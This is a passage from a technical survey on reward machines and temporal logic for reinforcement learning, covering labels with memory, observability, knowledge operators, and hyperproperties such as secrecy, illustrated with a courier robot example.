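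If the robot picks up different kinds of parcel and must return them in reverse order, one counter is not enough, but a stack is, because the last parcel added is the first removed. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, recall that deterministic automata with a stack are strictly more expressive than machines with one counter, and that machines with two or more counters can simulate any computer program. The table lists some requirements that become expressible as labels gain memory. In the second row, each label has its own automaton; in every other row, one machine computes all the labels.

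| What may compute the labels | Requirement that becomes expressible in LTL | LTL compared with automata |
|---|---|---|
| the current state only | the robot is always docked | automata express more |
| automata with at most two states | Parity | automata express more |
| automata of any size | docked at every $m$-th step, for any $m$ | equal |
| a machine with one counter | never more returns than pickups | equal |
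| a machine with one stack | returns in reverse order of pickup | equal |
| any program | docked at every step whose number is prime | equal |
| any past-only rule | Strong Go | equal |

### Reward languages with more memory

Recent reward languages use similar kinds of memory, but some put it in the machine and others in the labels. Varricchione and colleagues add a stack to a reward machine and keep each label a function of a single transition. In one of their examples, an agent has to find a treasure in a maze and then retrace its path to the exit. The labels indicate the direction of each move and whether the agent has reached the treasure or the exit. The machine pushes each direction onto the stack on the way in. On the way out, the agent must always move in the opposite direction to the one on top of the stack.

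Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, write rewards in an existing language for checking programs as they run. Its specifications can store values in variables, so one specification covers the task "$N$ times $A$, then $N$ times $B$" for all $N$, which no reward machine can do. As the monitor reads events, it rewrites the specification into a description of what must happen next. These descriptions serve the same purpose as a reward machine's states, but there can be infinitely many of them. They leave the exact expressive power of the language open.

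One of their experiments compares this language with counting reward automata, which are reward machines with counters. The agent sees a number $N$ once, visits $B$ and $C$, and then has to visit $D$ exactly $N$ times. Agents with the new language learned the task for every $N$ from 1 to 10, while agents with counting reward automata failed whenever $N$ was greater than 3. The automata needed a separate label for each possible number, and the designers had defined labels only up to 3, a limit that Donnelly and colleagues call arbitrary. Memory was not the problem, since the automata had counters. In the new language, a single event pattern can match any number and store it. The result therefore reflects how the labels were defined more than what the machines can compute.

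In *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring*, Adalat and Belardinelli (2025) use labels that hold to a degree between 0 and 1, and a machine with registers that store the highest and lowest values so far. They prove that a policy needs no memory of its own if it can see the combined state of the machine and the environment. This combined state must include the registers because the reward depends on them, but their formal definition leaves them out.

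Two recent papers use signal temporal logic (STL), which extends temporal logic to real-valued measurements and time limits, but they put the memory in opposite places. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* keeps an ordinary reward machine and computes its labels from the history so far. Each STL formula has a robustness score that measures how clearly a signal satisfies or violates it. While the signal is incomplete, an algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the score, and a label indicates whether one of these bounds has passed a threshold. The paper recommends formulas with a short time horizon, which need only a sliding window of recent measurements.

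Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, leave the labels as inequalities about the current state and translate the whole formula into an automaton with clocks, using the automaton's positions and clock readings as memory. They report that a policy whose expected return reaches the maximum of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

| Reward language | What a label depends on | Memory in the machine |
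|---|---|---|
| Varricchione and colleagues | one transition | a stack |
| Donnelly and colleagues | one event, possibly with a number | stored variables |
| Adalat and Belardinelli | one state, to a degree | registers |
| *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* | the history so far | finitely many states |
| Bozkurt and colleagues | one state | positions and clock readings |

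### The same objective with memory in either place

An objective defined with memory in the machine can also be defined with memory in the labels. Varricchione and colleagues, for example, use a machine with a stack. At each step, its reward depends on the machine's state $u$, the label symbol $\sigma$ of the latest transition and the symbol $z$ on top of the stack. Each has finitely many possible values, and the trace so far determines all three. For each combination, let a past-only label $\ell_{u,\sigma,z}$ hold exactly when these are the current values. A Markov reward that equals $\delta_r(u,\sigma,z)$ when $\ell_{u,\sigma,z}$ holds matches the machine's reward at every step of every trace, so the two give every policy the same expected return for any discount factor.

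The construction also works in reverse. If a deterministic automaton with a stack computes the labels for an ordinary reward machine, we can merge the two into a single machine that has a stack and reads memoryless labels. The same holds if the automaton has counters, clocks or stored variables instead of a stack.

For example, suppose the courier must dock within ten steps of every pickup. A labeling function could look back over the history and report when a pickup is more than ten steps old and the robot has not docked since. A reward machine with a single state then gives a penalty for this label. Or a machine could start a clock at the first pickup after each docking and give the penalty when the clock passes ten. The penalties are the same on every trace. (The two STL papers would not necessarily produce this reward, since one leaves the rewards to the designer and the other derives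 them from the automaton's acceptance condition.)

A stack therefore adds expressive power to a reward machine only if the labels cannot use a stack themselves. Varricchione and colleagues use memoryless labels for machines with and without a stack, and under that condition they are correct that the stack makes reward machines more expressive.

What the agent can see still matters for learning. Donnelly and colleagues compared their method with an earlier system, RMLGym, that computes rewards from the same specification but hides the monitor's state from the agent. In the number task with $N$ fixed at 1, agents that could see the monitor's state learned to succeed reliably within 1,000 episodes, while agents trained with RMLGym did not. Moving to the letter $C$ should earn a reward if the agent has already visited $B$ and a penalty otherwise, and an agent next to $C$ cannot tell these cases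 apart without the monitor's state.

If the agent sees the whole stack, its policy needs an entry for every possible stack, and the number of possible stacks can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that use only the top $k$ symbols. In the maze, one symbol is enough, because the top of the stack determines the next move.

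## What if a label may use only what is observed?

A label can be past-only, computable and memoryless and still depend on something that nobody in the building can see. The courier's state includes the contents of its parcel, so a simulator can evaluate "the robot is carrying medicine" by looking up one variable. If the parcel is sealed, neither the robot nor a guard in the corridor can tell whether the label holds. A further restriction is to allow only labels determined by what a given observer sees.

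### Observation maps and observable labels

An observation map $O$ assigns to each state what the observer sees in that state. Each prefix of a trace then produces an observation history,

$$O(\xi_{\le t}) = O(s_0)\,O(s_1)\cdots O(s_t).$$

If the observer also sees the robot's actions, the observation history includes them. Two prefixes look alike if they produce the same observation history, and two traces look alike if their prefixes look alike at every step. A past-only label is observable if it has the same value on any two prefixes that look alike.

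Probability theorists call such a label measurable with respect to the observations, which here means that it is a function of the observation history. The function maps each history that can occur to the label's value on a prefix that produces it. The choice of prefix doesn't matter, since the label has the same value on all prefixes that produce the same history.

This definition gives the observer a perfect memory and a clock. *A Program Refinement Framework Supporting Reasoning about Knowledge and Time* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses, 2000) uses a more general definition, in which an agent has a local state containing whatever it currently sees and remembers. The agent cannot distinguish two moments at which its local state is the same, even if they come at different times. If the courier's local state is only its position, Wolper's label for the even steps is not observable to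 the courier, for the same reason that it is not memoryless.

### Traces that look alike get the same verdict

If two traces look alike, every observable label has the same value at each step of both, so any formula over those labels is true on both or false on both. A requirement can therefore be expressed exactly over observable labels only if, for every such pair of traces, it holds on both or on neither. This argument does not depend on LTL, so it also applies to automata, stacks and thresholds on returns.

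For example, let *Cool* be the requirement that a robot carrying medicine never enter the boiler room. A guard who sees only the robot's route cannot distinguish a trip through the boiler room with books from the same trip with medicine. Only the second trip violates Cool, so no formula over the guard's labels can express Cool. Parity, Finiteness and Frequency depend only on when the robot is docked, so two traces that look the same to this guard either both satisfy or both violate each of these requirements. Even so, LTL cannot express Frequency over any past-only labels.

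Observable labels are enough for requirements that fit one of the four basic patterns. Suppose $\Box p$ expresses $R$ for some past-only label $p$, and $R$ never separates traces that look alike. Let $p'$ hold as long as some trace in $R$ fits the observation history so far. This label is observable, and it always holds on traces in $R$. Conversely, if it always holds on a trace $\xi$, then for every $t$ some trace in $R$ looks like $\xi$ up to step $t$. Because there are only finitely many states and actions, a subsequence of these traces converges to a trace that looks like $\xi$ forever. This limit is in $R$ because $R$ is closed, so $\xi$ is in $R$ because $R$ never separates traces that look alike. Applying the argument to complements and countable unions covers $\Diamond$, $\Box\Diamond$ and $\Diamond\Box$.

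Restricting labels to what is observed does not restore the difference between LTL and automata, or between Markov rewards and reward machines. If a deterministic machine reads only observable labels, a label that tracks its state is also observable, so it is still allowed. The restriction weakens all of these formalisms together.

### The agent, the monitor and the designer

The same label can be observable to one party and not to another. The courier robot may see only its own position, a corridor monitor may see the robot but not the inside of the lift, and a designer with a simulator can see everything. Reward machines usually use a labeling function on true states, which fits the designer's view. It also fits the agent's view if the agent sees the full state.

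Some definitions require only that at least one agent can observe each fact. Van Ditmarsch, Goubault and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge and simplicial complexes*, call a model local if, for each variable, there is at least one agent whose local state always determines its value. Their muddy children example meets this condition because each child can see whether the others have mud on their foreheads, though she cannot see her own. The other children can therefore observe whether the first child is muddy, but the first child cannot.

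If a label depends on more than the agent sees, it can state a requirement that the agent cannot reliably meet. Suppose medicine must go to the clinic and books to the library, and the courier's sealed parcel is equally likely to contain either. Let $c$ hold when the robot delivers the parcel to the right place. The formula $\Diamond c$ expresses the requirement exactly. But a robot that sees only its own position behaves in the same way whatever is in the parcel. If it delivers to the clinic with probability $x$ and to the library with probability $y$, and makes only one delivery, it succeeds with probability

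$$\tfrac12 x + \tfrac12 y \le \tfrac12.$$

Training cannot raise this limit. The designer can still use the formula to measure how often the robot fails. The courier could do better only with more information, for instance by taking the parcel to a scanner first.

Rewards can also supply the missing information. If the robot sees its rewards and gets a penalty for its first step towards the wrong building, the penalty reveals what is in the parcel and the robot can turn round. A policy that relies on this will fail after deployment if the penalty is no longer computed. The agents in the earlier experiment that could not see the monitor's state could have worked it out from their own history, but the robot cannot work out what is in a sealed parcel from its history of positions.

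### Knowledge as a label that the agent can evaluate

Logicians who study knowledge use a similar restriction. An agent knows a fact $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true at every moment that the agent cannot distinguish from the present one. In 1998, Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses introduced a logic that can express this with a quantifier over labels. They call a proposition local to an agent if it depends only on the agent's local state. An agent then knows $\varphi$ if some proposition local to the agent is true now and implies $\varphi$. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Su (2002), in *Modal Logics with a Linear Hierarchy of Local Propositional Quantifiers*, write this as

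$$K_i\varphi \;\equiv\; \exists_i p\,\big(p \wedge \Box(p \to \varphi)\big),$$

where $\exists_i$ ranges over the propositions local to agent $i$, and $\Box$ here means "at all possible worlds" rather than "at all later steps".

The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose $\varphi$ is true at every moment that the agent cannot distinguish from now, and let $p$ be "the agent's local state is the present one". Then $p$ is local, true now, and implies $\varphi$. Conversely, if some local $p$ is true now and implies $\varphi$, then $p$ is true at every moment the agent cannot distinguish from now, and so is $\varphi$.

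Without the restriction to local propositions, the definition would be trivial. If $p$ could be any proposition, we could choose $\varphi$ itself, which certainly implies $\varphi$. An agent would then know every fact that happens to be true, including the contents of a sealed parcel. An unrestricted label for "the requirement is met" makes expressiveness trivial in the same way. If, on the other hand, $p$ could only be always true or always false, the agent would know only what is true everywhere. (Which local propositions imply $\varphi$ depends on which traces the system can produce, so "the agent knows $\varphi$" is a system-dependent label.)

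The restriction achieves little if the choice of $p$ may differ from one run to the next. Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Moses show this in their 2000 paper with a program that performs an action once if a fact is true and twice otherwise. The specification requires only that some local test decide between once and twice. If we check the program on one run at a time, it always meets the specification, even when the agent has no access to the fact. The test "always true" fits a run with one action, and "always false" fits a run with two. Both tests are local because they are constant. But if two runs look alike to the agent and the program acts once in the first and twice in the second, no single local test fits both. Engelhardt et al. therefore evaluate programs on sets of runs and require the same test for every run in a set.

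### Observable conditions on either side of a requirement

If a requirement is not observable, two observable conditions come closest to it. Let $R^-$ be the set of traces for which every trace that looks the same is in $R$, and let $R^+$ be the set of traces for which at least one trace that looks the same is in $R$. Then

$$R^- \subseteq R \subseteq R^+,$$

and neither $R^-$ nor $R^+$ separates traces that look alike. Any other condition that respects the observations and guarantees $R$ is contained in $R^-$, since if it accepts a trace, it accepts all traces that look the same, and these must all be in $R$. So $R^-$ is the weakest such condition that guarantees $R$. By a similar argument, $R^+$ is the strongest such condition that $R$ implies.

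If the guard sees only the route, $R^-$ for Cool requires the robot never to enter the boiler room, whatever it is carrying. $R^+$ contains every trace, because the parcel might contain books on any route. If $R$ is omega-regular, $R^+$ is too, because an automaton can guess the hidden part of the state as it reads the observations. $R^-$ is also omega-regular, because it is the complement of the set $R^+$ computed for the complement of $R$. LTL over observable finite-state labels can therefore express both.

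For a fact at a single moment, the corresponding conditions are $K_i\varphi$, the agent knows $\varphi$, and $\neg K_i\neg\varphi$, the agent cannot rule $\varphi$ out. Engelhardt and colleagues (2002) state that the local propositions are closed under unions and complements. The union of all local propositions that imply $\varphi$ is therefore local, and it is $K_i\varphi$. By the same argument, $K_i\neg\varphi$ is the union of all local propositions that imply $\neg\varphi$, so its complement, $\neg K_i\neg\varphi$, is the strongest local proposition that $\varphi$ implies.

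A guaranteeing condition can be enough for an agent that has to act. Engelhardt and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts at position 0 in a corridor. At each step it either stays where it is or moves one position forward, and it controls only when to halt. It must eventually halt at position 2, 3 or 4. Its sensor reading is off by at most 1. Suppose the readings are 0, 1, 2 and the robot then halts. Its positions may have been 0, 1, 2, which satisfies the requirement, or 0, 0, 1, which violates it. The robot cannot tell these two traces apart, so no formula over its observable labels can express the requirement exactly.

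The robot can nevertheless always meet the requirement by halting at the first reading above 2. Such a reading means that its position is at least 2, and it cannot have passed 4, because any reading at position 4 is above 2. This assumes only that the robot does not stand still forever without halting. The rule is not the weakest observable condition that guarantees the requirement, since a robot that ignores the first reading of exactly 3 and halts at the second one is also safe. But it is easy to compute, whereas checking whether an agent's local state is enough to know a fact can take a great deal of computation. The three authors therefore allow tests that are sound but incomplete. A positive result means that the fact is true, but the test may miss cases in which the agent could have known it.

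A third option is a label that holds when the requirement is sufficiently likely given the observations:

$$P\big(R \mid O(\xi_{\le t})\big) \ge c.$$

If the model behind $P$ is correct, then at any step at least a fraction $c$ of the traces on which the label holds meet $R$. The probability of $R$ given the observations so far almost surely converges, by a more general form of Lévy's law. But its limit is the probability of $R$ given all the observations, which may be neither 0 nor 1. If half of all parcels contain medicine and the route gives no clue, the probability of Cool stays at one half once the robot has entered the boiler room. A formula over observable labels can therefore agree with $R$ almost surely only if the full sequence of observations almost surely determines whether the trace meets $R$.

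### A sensor that is right 90% of the time

Suppose the courier's brake is either sound or faulty from the start, with probability one half each. At every step a sensor reads "fault" or "no fault", and each reading is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. By Bayes' rule, after one reading of "fault" the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{0.9 \cdot 0.5}{0.9 \cdot 0.5 + 0.1 \cdot 0.5} = 0.9.$$

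Each further reading of "fault" multiplies the odds of a fault by 9, and each reading of "no fault" divides them by 9. Three readings of "fault" give odds of 729 to 1, or a probability of about 0.9986. Two readings of "fault" and one of "no fault" give a probability of 0.9 again, because only the difference between the two counts matters. The table shows how the result depends on the prior probability of a fault.

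| "Fault" readings minus "no fault" readings | Prior 1 in 2 | Prior 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.98 |

The probability of a fault never reaches 1, because a sound brake can produce any finite sequence of readings. So the robot never knows whether the brake is faulty. The two observable conditions closest to "the brake is faulty" are "the robot knows the brake is faulty" and "the robot cannot rule out a fault". Neither is useful, since the first never holds and the second always does. A threshold on the probability is more informative. For example, if the penalty is 1 for stopping with a sound brake and 19 for driving with a faulty one, the robot should stop as soon as the probability of a fault exceeds 0.05.

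The form of the formula also matters. Let $p$ hold when there have been more "fault" readings than "no fault" readings. In the long run, 90% of the readings are correct, so $\Diamond\Box p$ agrees with "the brake is faulty" almost surely. No formula $\Diamond p$ over observable labels agrees with it almost surely. If the label can hold after some sequence of readings, a sound brake produces that sequence with positive probability, and if the label can never hold, the formula misses every fault. An alarm that cannot be withdrawn will therefore sometimes be false. For example, an alarm that goes off once "fault" readings outnumber "no fault" readings by 3 eventually goes off with probability 1 for a faulty brake and 1/729 for a sound one.

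These figures assume that the sensor's errors are independent. If the sensor repeated its first reading forever, a thousand readings of "fault" would give the same probability as one. Even with independent errors, more readings help only because the fault is permanent. If the brake became faulty or sound at random at every step, the robot would get only one reading of each condition, and the probability would stay at 0.9. A robot that had to stop at every step with a fault, and stopped only when the sensor read "fault", would eventually fail to stop at such a step.

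### What reward machine papers assume about labels

Three recent papers on reward machines give the learner less than full information, but they differ in what they hide. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* starts with a perfect labeling function and states formally what its labels must preserve. The reward must be a function of the sequence of labels and the current state,

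$$r(h_{t+1}) = r(\lambda_{t+1}, s_{t+1}),$$

where $h$ is the full history and $\lambda$ the label sequence, and termination must satisfy a similar condition. It then replaces the perfect labels with probabilities that the agent calculates from sensor readings. The perfect labels still determine the reward, but the agent no longer sees them.

In one of its examples, a sensor detects a coffee machine 99% of the time when the agent is at one and gives a false alarm 1% of the time when it isn't. Two of the 108 cells in an office grid contain a coffee machine, so if the agent is equally likely to be in any cell, the prior is 2/108 and a detection is correct with probability of only about 0.65. But an agent that has learned to fetch coffee will be at a machine more often, so the right probability depends on its policy.

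Three further assumptions limit the effect of the noise. The probability of each label depends only on that label's latest sensor reading. The agent always knows when an episode has ended. The reward is 1 if the agent reached the goal, −1 if it failed irrecoverably and 0 otherwise. So the agent always learns the episode's outcome exactly, even though individual labels are uncertain. The stated justification is that a supervisor, such as a human, could judge whether the task is complete. The first assumption also discards information, because in the office grid the agent sees its position and could in principle combine readings from many visits to the same cell.

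To learn a reward machine, the method samples possible label sequences from the probabilities, shortens them, and searches for a small machine that fits most of them. It shortens each sequence by removing steps with no labels and then merging consecutive steps with identical labels, and the learner observes only the result. If $d$ is the only label, a robot that docks at steps 0 and 2 and one that docks at steps 0 and 3 both produce a single $d$, although only the second has already violated Parity. No learner can therefore recover Parity from such data, however accurate the sensors are.

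In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* by Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), the labels are exact, and each is a known function of the environment's state. The learner observes an agent's actions but not its rewards or the state of its reward machine. If the agent acts differently in the same environment state after two different label sequences, the learner can infer that the sequences lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues prove that a learner who knows the agent's optimal policy for all label sequences up to some finite length can recover the machine up to policy-equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent if they produce the same optimal behaviour after every label sequence possible in the environment. For example, giving the courier a reward of 1 for each docked step and 0 otherwise is policy-equivalent to giving rewards of 6 and 5. The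 learner also cannot distinguish machines that differ only on label sequences that never occur in this environment.

Shehab and colleagues also offer an optional condition for tasks where the time the agent spends on a stage does not matter. If a label takes the machine into a state, repeating the label must leave it there. The two-state clock for Parity breaks this condition because it changes state at every step.

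In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, the learner knows neither the reward machine nor the labeling function. The labels are still memoryless, so the machine's memory must hold any fact that depends on the history, unless the state already records it.

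## Can labels on single traces express requirements about many traces?

The restrictions considered so far limit which part of a trace a label may depend on. Even labels that may depend on the whole trace, including the future, cannot express some requirements, such as secrecy, because no single trace can meet or violate them.

### Trace properties and hyperproperties

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) models a system as a non-empty set of infinite traces, and defines a hyperproperty as the set of systems that a requirement allows. A trace property $P$ corresponds to the hyperproperty that allows exactly the systems $T$ with $T \subseteq P$. The paper gives the example of a service agreement that requires a mean response time of less than one second. This is a trace property if the mean is taken within each execution, but not if it is taken over all executions, because a slow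 execution is then acceptable if the others are fast enough.

An example with three couriers shows that Secrecy is not a trace property. The first has one trace, in which it carries books and takes the lift. The second has one trace, in which it carries medicine and takes the stairs. Both satisfy Secrecy, since each has only one possible parcel and there is nothing to compare. The third has both traces and violates Secrecy, because its route reveals the parcel.

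Let $L$ be any labeling function whose input is a single trace, let $\varphi$ be any formula, and let $P$ be the set of traces on which $\varphi$ is true. If $\varphi$ accepts both one-trace couriers, both traces are in $P$, so $\varphi$ also accepts the courier that has both. Therefore $\varphi$ gives the wrong verdict on at least one of the three systems. The proof makes no assumption about how $L$ works, so it covers labels that depend on the future or that no program can compute.

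A second proof avoids couriers with only one possible parcel, which arguably have no secret to keep. Suppose a courier tosses a coin at the dock to choose between the lift and the stairs, whatever it is carrying. It has four traces and satisfies Secrecy. If we remove the traces with books on the stairs and medicine in the lift, the remaining two violate Secrecy, but any formula that is true on all four traces is true on those two. Clarkson and Schneider make the same point about program development. A program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily, keeps the secret. Programmers often refine such a program by removing some of its possible behaviours, which never invalidates a trace property. But if they remove every behaviour except outputting the secret bit, the program leaks it.

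Together, the two proofs show that a hyperproperty is equivalent to a trace property if and only if every non-empty subset of an allowed system is allowed and every union of allowed systems is allowed. Trace properties meet both conditions. Conversely, if a hyperproperty meets them, let $P$ be the union of all allowed systems. Then $P$ is allowed, and so is every non-empty subset of it, so the allowed systems are exactly those contained in $P$.

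A designer can still choose a trace property that guarantees Secrecy, such as "the robot always takes one particular route through the lift". But there is no weakest trace property that guarantees Secrecy. A fixed route by the stairs also guarantees it, and any trace property that permits both routes with both parcels also permits the courier that takes books in the lift and medicine up the stairs, which violates Secrecy.

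### Expected values cannot express Secrecy either

Scoring policies by expected return does not remove the problem. Let $g$ be any real-valued function of traces. It could be a discounted return, a limit average or the truth value of a formula, over any labels that depend on one trace. If a policy produces trace $\xi$ with probability $P(\xi)$, its score is

$$J(P) = \sum_{\xi} P(\xi)\, g(\xi),$$

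with an integral instead of the sum if there are uncountably many traces. The score is linear in $P$, so a policy that tosses a fair coin at the start and then follows one of two other policies gets the average of their scores.

Suppose a designer wants the courier to deliver its parcel with probability at least one half and does not care how far above one half the probability is. The courier decides once, at the dock. It delivers with probability $x$ and otherwise stays where it is. Let $\xi_1$ be the trace with a delivery and $\xi_0$ the one without. Then

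$$J(x) = (1-x)\,g(\xi_0) + x\,g(\xi_1).$$

Indifference between $x = 1/2$ and $x = 1$ means $J(1/2) = J(1)$, which implies $g(\xi_0) = g(\xi_1)$. The courier that never delivers then gets the same score as the others. If $g$ is 1 for a delivery and 0 otherwise, the condition $J \ge 1/2$ expresses the requirement, but this threshold applies to the expected value and is not part of any label or reward.

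Linearity also rules out a reward for Secrecy. Suppose books and medicine are equally likely, and compare four couriers. Two keep the secret, one by always taking the lift and the other by always taking the stairs. The other two leak it, one by taking the lift only with books and the other by taking it only with medicine. Tossing a coin to choose between the two secret-keeping couriers gives each of the four combinations of parcel and route a probability of one quarter, and so does tossing a coin to choose between the two leaking ones. The two pairs must therefore have the same average score for every $g$, so no reward can score both secret-keeping couriers above both leaking ones. For instance, a reward of 1 for the lift and 0 for the stairs gives the secret-keeping couriers 1 and 0, and each leaking courier one half.

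### Labels that depend on the system

A label that takes the system as input removes both limits, so the full collapse returns. The label $h$ from the general collapse construction expresses Secrecy or any other hyperproperty, and a reward for a label that marks the acceptable policies expresses "deliver with probability at least one half". The linearity argument fails because $g$ now depends on $x$ as well as the trace.

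The earlier restrictions don't prevent this. The label $h$ could hold at every step of every trace of an acceptable system and at no step of an unacceptable one. It is then constant within any one system, so it depends on no future steps, needs no memory and is trivially observable. For a finite-state system and many kinds of requirement, a program can compute its value. Only a rule that forbids labels from taking the system as an input excludes $h$. But several useful techniques for hyperproperties need more than one trace, and it matters how much of the system each technique lets the labels depend on.

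### Running copies side by side

The simplest technique is to run the system several times and treat the runs as one. Clarkson and Schneider define the self-composition $T \times T$ as the set of traces formed by pairing the steps of two traces of $T$. If the courier has exactly one route for each parcel, secrecy requires any two of its routes to be the same. The formula $\Box e$ over the self-composition expresses this requirement if the label $e$ means "both copies are in the same place".

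In this reduction, the label $e$ depends only on the current pair of states, and the designer can define it without knowing how the courier behaves. The comparison of all traces comes from evaluating the formula on every pair of traces. Clarkson and Schneider prove a general version for what they call $k$-safety requirements, where at most $k$ finite traces are enough to show any violation. For each such requirement, there is a safety property that the $k$-fold self-composition of a system satisfies exactly when the system satisfies the requirement.

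The number of copies limits which requirements can be expressed, even when labels may depend on $k$ whole traces in any way. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system splits a secret into $k$ shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it, and must never output all the shares, even across different executions. Suppose the system has $k$ traces, each of which outputs a different share. Any $k-1$ of these traces form a system that meets the requirement, so a formula that compares only $k-1$ traces at a time must accept every such combination, and therefore also the full system, which outputs all the shares. No fixed number of copies is enough for the more general requirement that covers secrets with any number of shares.

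Self-composition is not enough for Secrecy in general. If one system is a subset of another, its self-composition is a subset of the other's, so any trace property that holds for the larger composition also holds for the smaller one. But the coin-tossing courier satisfies Secrecy while a subset of its traces does not.

Pairs of runs are more useful when probabilities count. Let the courier make two independent trips, with books and medicine equally likely on each. If it takes the lift on both trips, it gets a reward of 1 if the parcels were different and −1 if they were the same. In all other cases it gets nothing. Let $p_b$ and $p_m$ be the probabilities that it takes the lift with books and with medicine. The expected reward is

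$$-\tfrac14\,(p_b - p_m)^2,$$

which is zero if the two probabilities are equal and negative otherwise. This expresses the stricter version of Secrecy that compares probabilities, a simple case of what Clarkson and Schneider call probabilistic noninterference.

| Courier | Keeps the secret | Expected reward for taking the lift, one trip | Expected reward for a pair of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| always takes the lift | yes | 1 | 0 |
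| always takes the stairs | yes | 0 | 0 |
| tosses a coin | yes | 1/2 | 0 |
| takes the lift only with books | no | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| takes the lift only with medicine | no | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The reward relies on the two kinds of parcel being equally likely. If the designer doesn't know how often each occurs, a similar reward over four trips works, provided that both occur.

Extra copies do not help with "deliver with probability at least one half". With $k$ independent trips, the expected reward is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in the delivery probability $x$. If every courier that meets the requirement earns the same expected reward, the polynomial is constant between one half and 1, and therefore constant everywhere. Once again, the courier that never delivers does as well as the others.

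### Labels for what an onlooker knows

The temporal logic HyperLTL adds quantifiers over traces to LTL and attaches each label to one of the traces. Let $V$ be the set of labels that describe the courier's visible position, and let $m$ mean "the parcel contains medicine". Suppose the only other possible parcel is books. Secrecy is then

$$\forall\pi\,\forall\pi'\,\exists\pi''.\;\Box\bigwedge_{a\in V}\big(a_{\pi''}\leftrightarrow a_{\pi}\big)\;\wedge\;\big(m_{\pi''}\leftrightarrow m_{\pi'}\big).$$

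For any two traces, some third trace must combine the route of the first with the parcel of the second. Each label is memoryless and describes a single trace, and the comparison between traces comes from the quantifiers.

Knowledge labels can replace the quantifiers. Let $K m$ mean that an onlooker who sees and remembers only the route knows, in the sense used earlier, that the parcel contains medicine, and consider

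$$\Box(\neg K m \wedge \neg K\neg m),$$

which requires that the onlooker never find out what is in the parcel. For a finite-state courier that sometimes carries books and sometimes medicine, this is equivalent to Secrecy. If every route is possible with either parcel, the onlooker can never rule one out. Conversely, if the onlooker can never rule out medicine on a given route, then for each step there is a trace with medicine that has followed the route up to that step. Since the courier has only finitely many states, some trace with medicine follows the route forever, and the same argument applies to books. (A courier that only ever carries books satisfies Secrecy but not this formula, because the onlooker knows the contents from the start.)

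A finite automaton can compute $Km$ from a model of the courier by tracking every state the courier could be in, given its route so far. The label is therefore past-only, finite-state and observable to the onlooker, but it still depends on the system. Like the probability label for Frequency, it can become incorrect when the policy changes. If a courier that always took the lift learns to take it only with books, an automaton built for the old policy still labels the onlooker as not knowing what is in the parcel.

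Knowledge labels thus express most of the requirement. The label checks whether a matching trace with the other parcel exists, and the formula only requires one to exist at every step. If the designer names the observers and the facts in advance, this is still far from the general collapse, because labels such as $K m$ can express what an onlooker could find out, but not that the courier delivers with probability at least one half.

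### Prophecies about the other trace

Verification tools often treat a formula of the form $\forall\pi\,\exists\pi'$ as a game in which one player builds $\pi$ step by step and another responds by building $\pi'$. If the second player can always win, the system satisfies the formula. *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) reports that this approach takes much less computation than the exact one, but can fail on systems that do satisfy the formula, because the second player does not know how $\pi$ will continue.

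For example, suppose the courier waits at the dock for one step before leaving. With books, it chooses between lift and stairs when it leaves. With medicine, it has to choose a step earlier because each route needs a different key, and the onlooker cannot see the keys. Both routes are possible with both parcels, so Secrecy holds. But if the courier carries books in the first player's trace, the second player may have to match its route in a trace with medicine. The second player must then pick a key before the first player has chosen the route, and the first player can always choose the route that key doesn't fit.

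A prophecy solves this by giving the second player one bit of information about the future of the first player's traces. Here, "the robot will take the lift at the next step" is enough. Beutner and Finkbeiner define a prophecy as an omega-regular set of traces, or of tuples of traces if the formula has several universal quantifiers, whereas Abadi and Lamport's prophecy variables record future behaviour as a sequence of states. Beutner and Finkbeiner prove that for any finite-state system and any formula with universal quantifiers followed by existential ones, some finite set of prophecies lets the second player win exactly if the system satisfies the formula.

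Their construction shows where the power comes from. For a formula $\forall\pi\,\exists\pi'.\,\psi$ in which $\psi$ is a safety property, let a deterministic automaton check $\psi$ on pairs of traces. For each automaton state $q$ and system state $s$, the prophecy is

$$\mathfrak P_{q,s} = \{\xi : \text{some trace } \xi' \text{ of the system from } s \text{ makes the automaton accept } (\xi,\xi') \text{ from } q\}.$$

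If this holds, the second player can safely move to $s$. These prophecies depend on the system because their definition refers to its traces. As labels in LTL, they would make the requirement almost trivial, since they alone would express the existential quantifier. Let $q_0$ be the automaton's starting state. The system satisfies $\forall\pi\,\exists\pi'.\,\psi$ exactly if, at step 0 of each of its traces, $\mathfrak P_{q_0,s}$ holds for at least one initial state $s$.

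In verification this is harmless. The first player sets a variable for each prophecy, and the modified formula has to hold only if these variables turn out to be correct. Beutner and Finkbeiner show that the modified system satisfies this formula exactly if the original system satisfies the original one, so the prophecies only help in finding a proof with the game. The construction still takes a lot of computation, and their prototype tool, HyPro, is limited to small systems.

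The difference between LTL and automata also matters for prophecies. In another example, a label at the first step of $\pi'$ must hold exactly if $b$ holds at some even-numbered step of $\pi$, so the second player has to know at the first step whether $b$ will hold at such a step. No LTL formula over the labels of $\pi$ can express this condition, for much the same reason that none expresses Parity, so no finite set of LTL prophecies is enough for the second player to win.

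### Monitors that know part of the system

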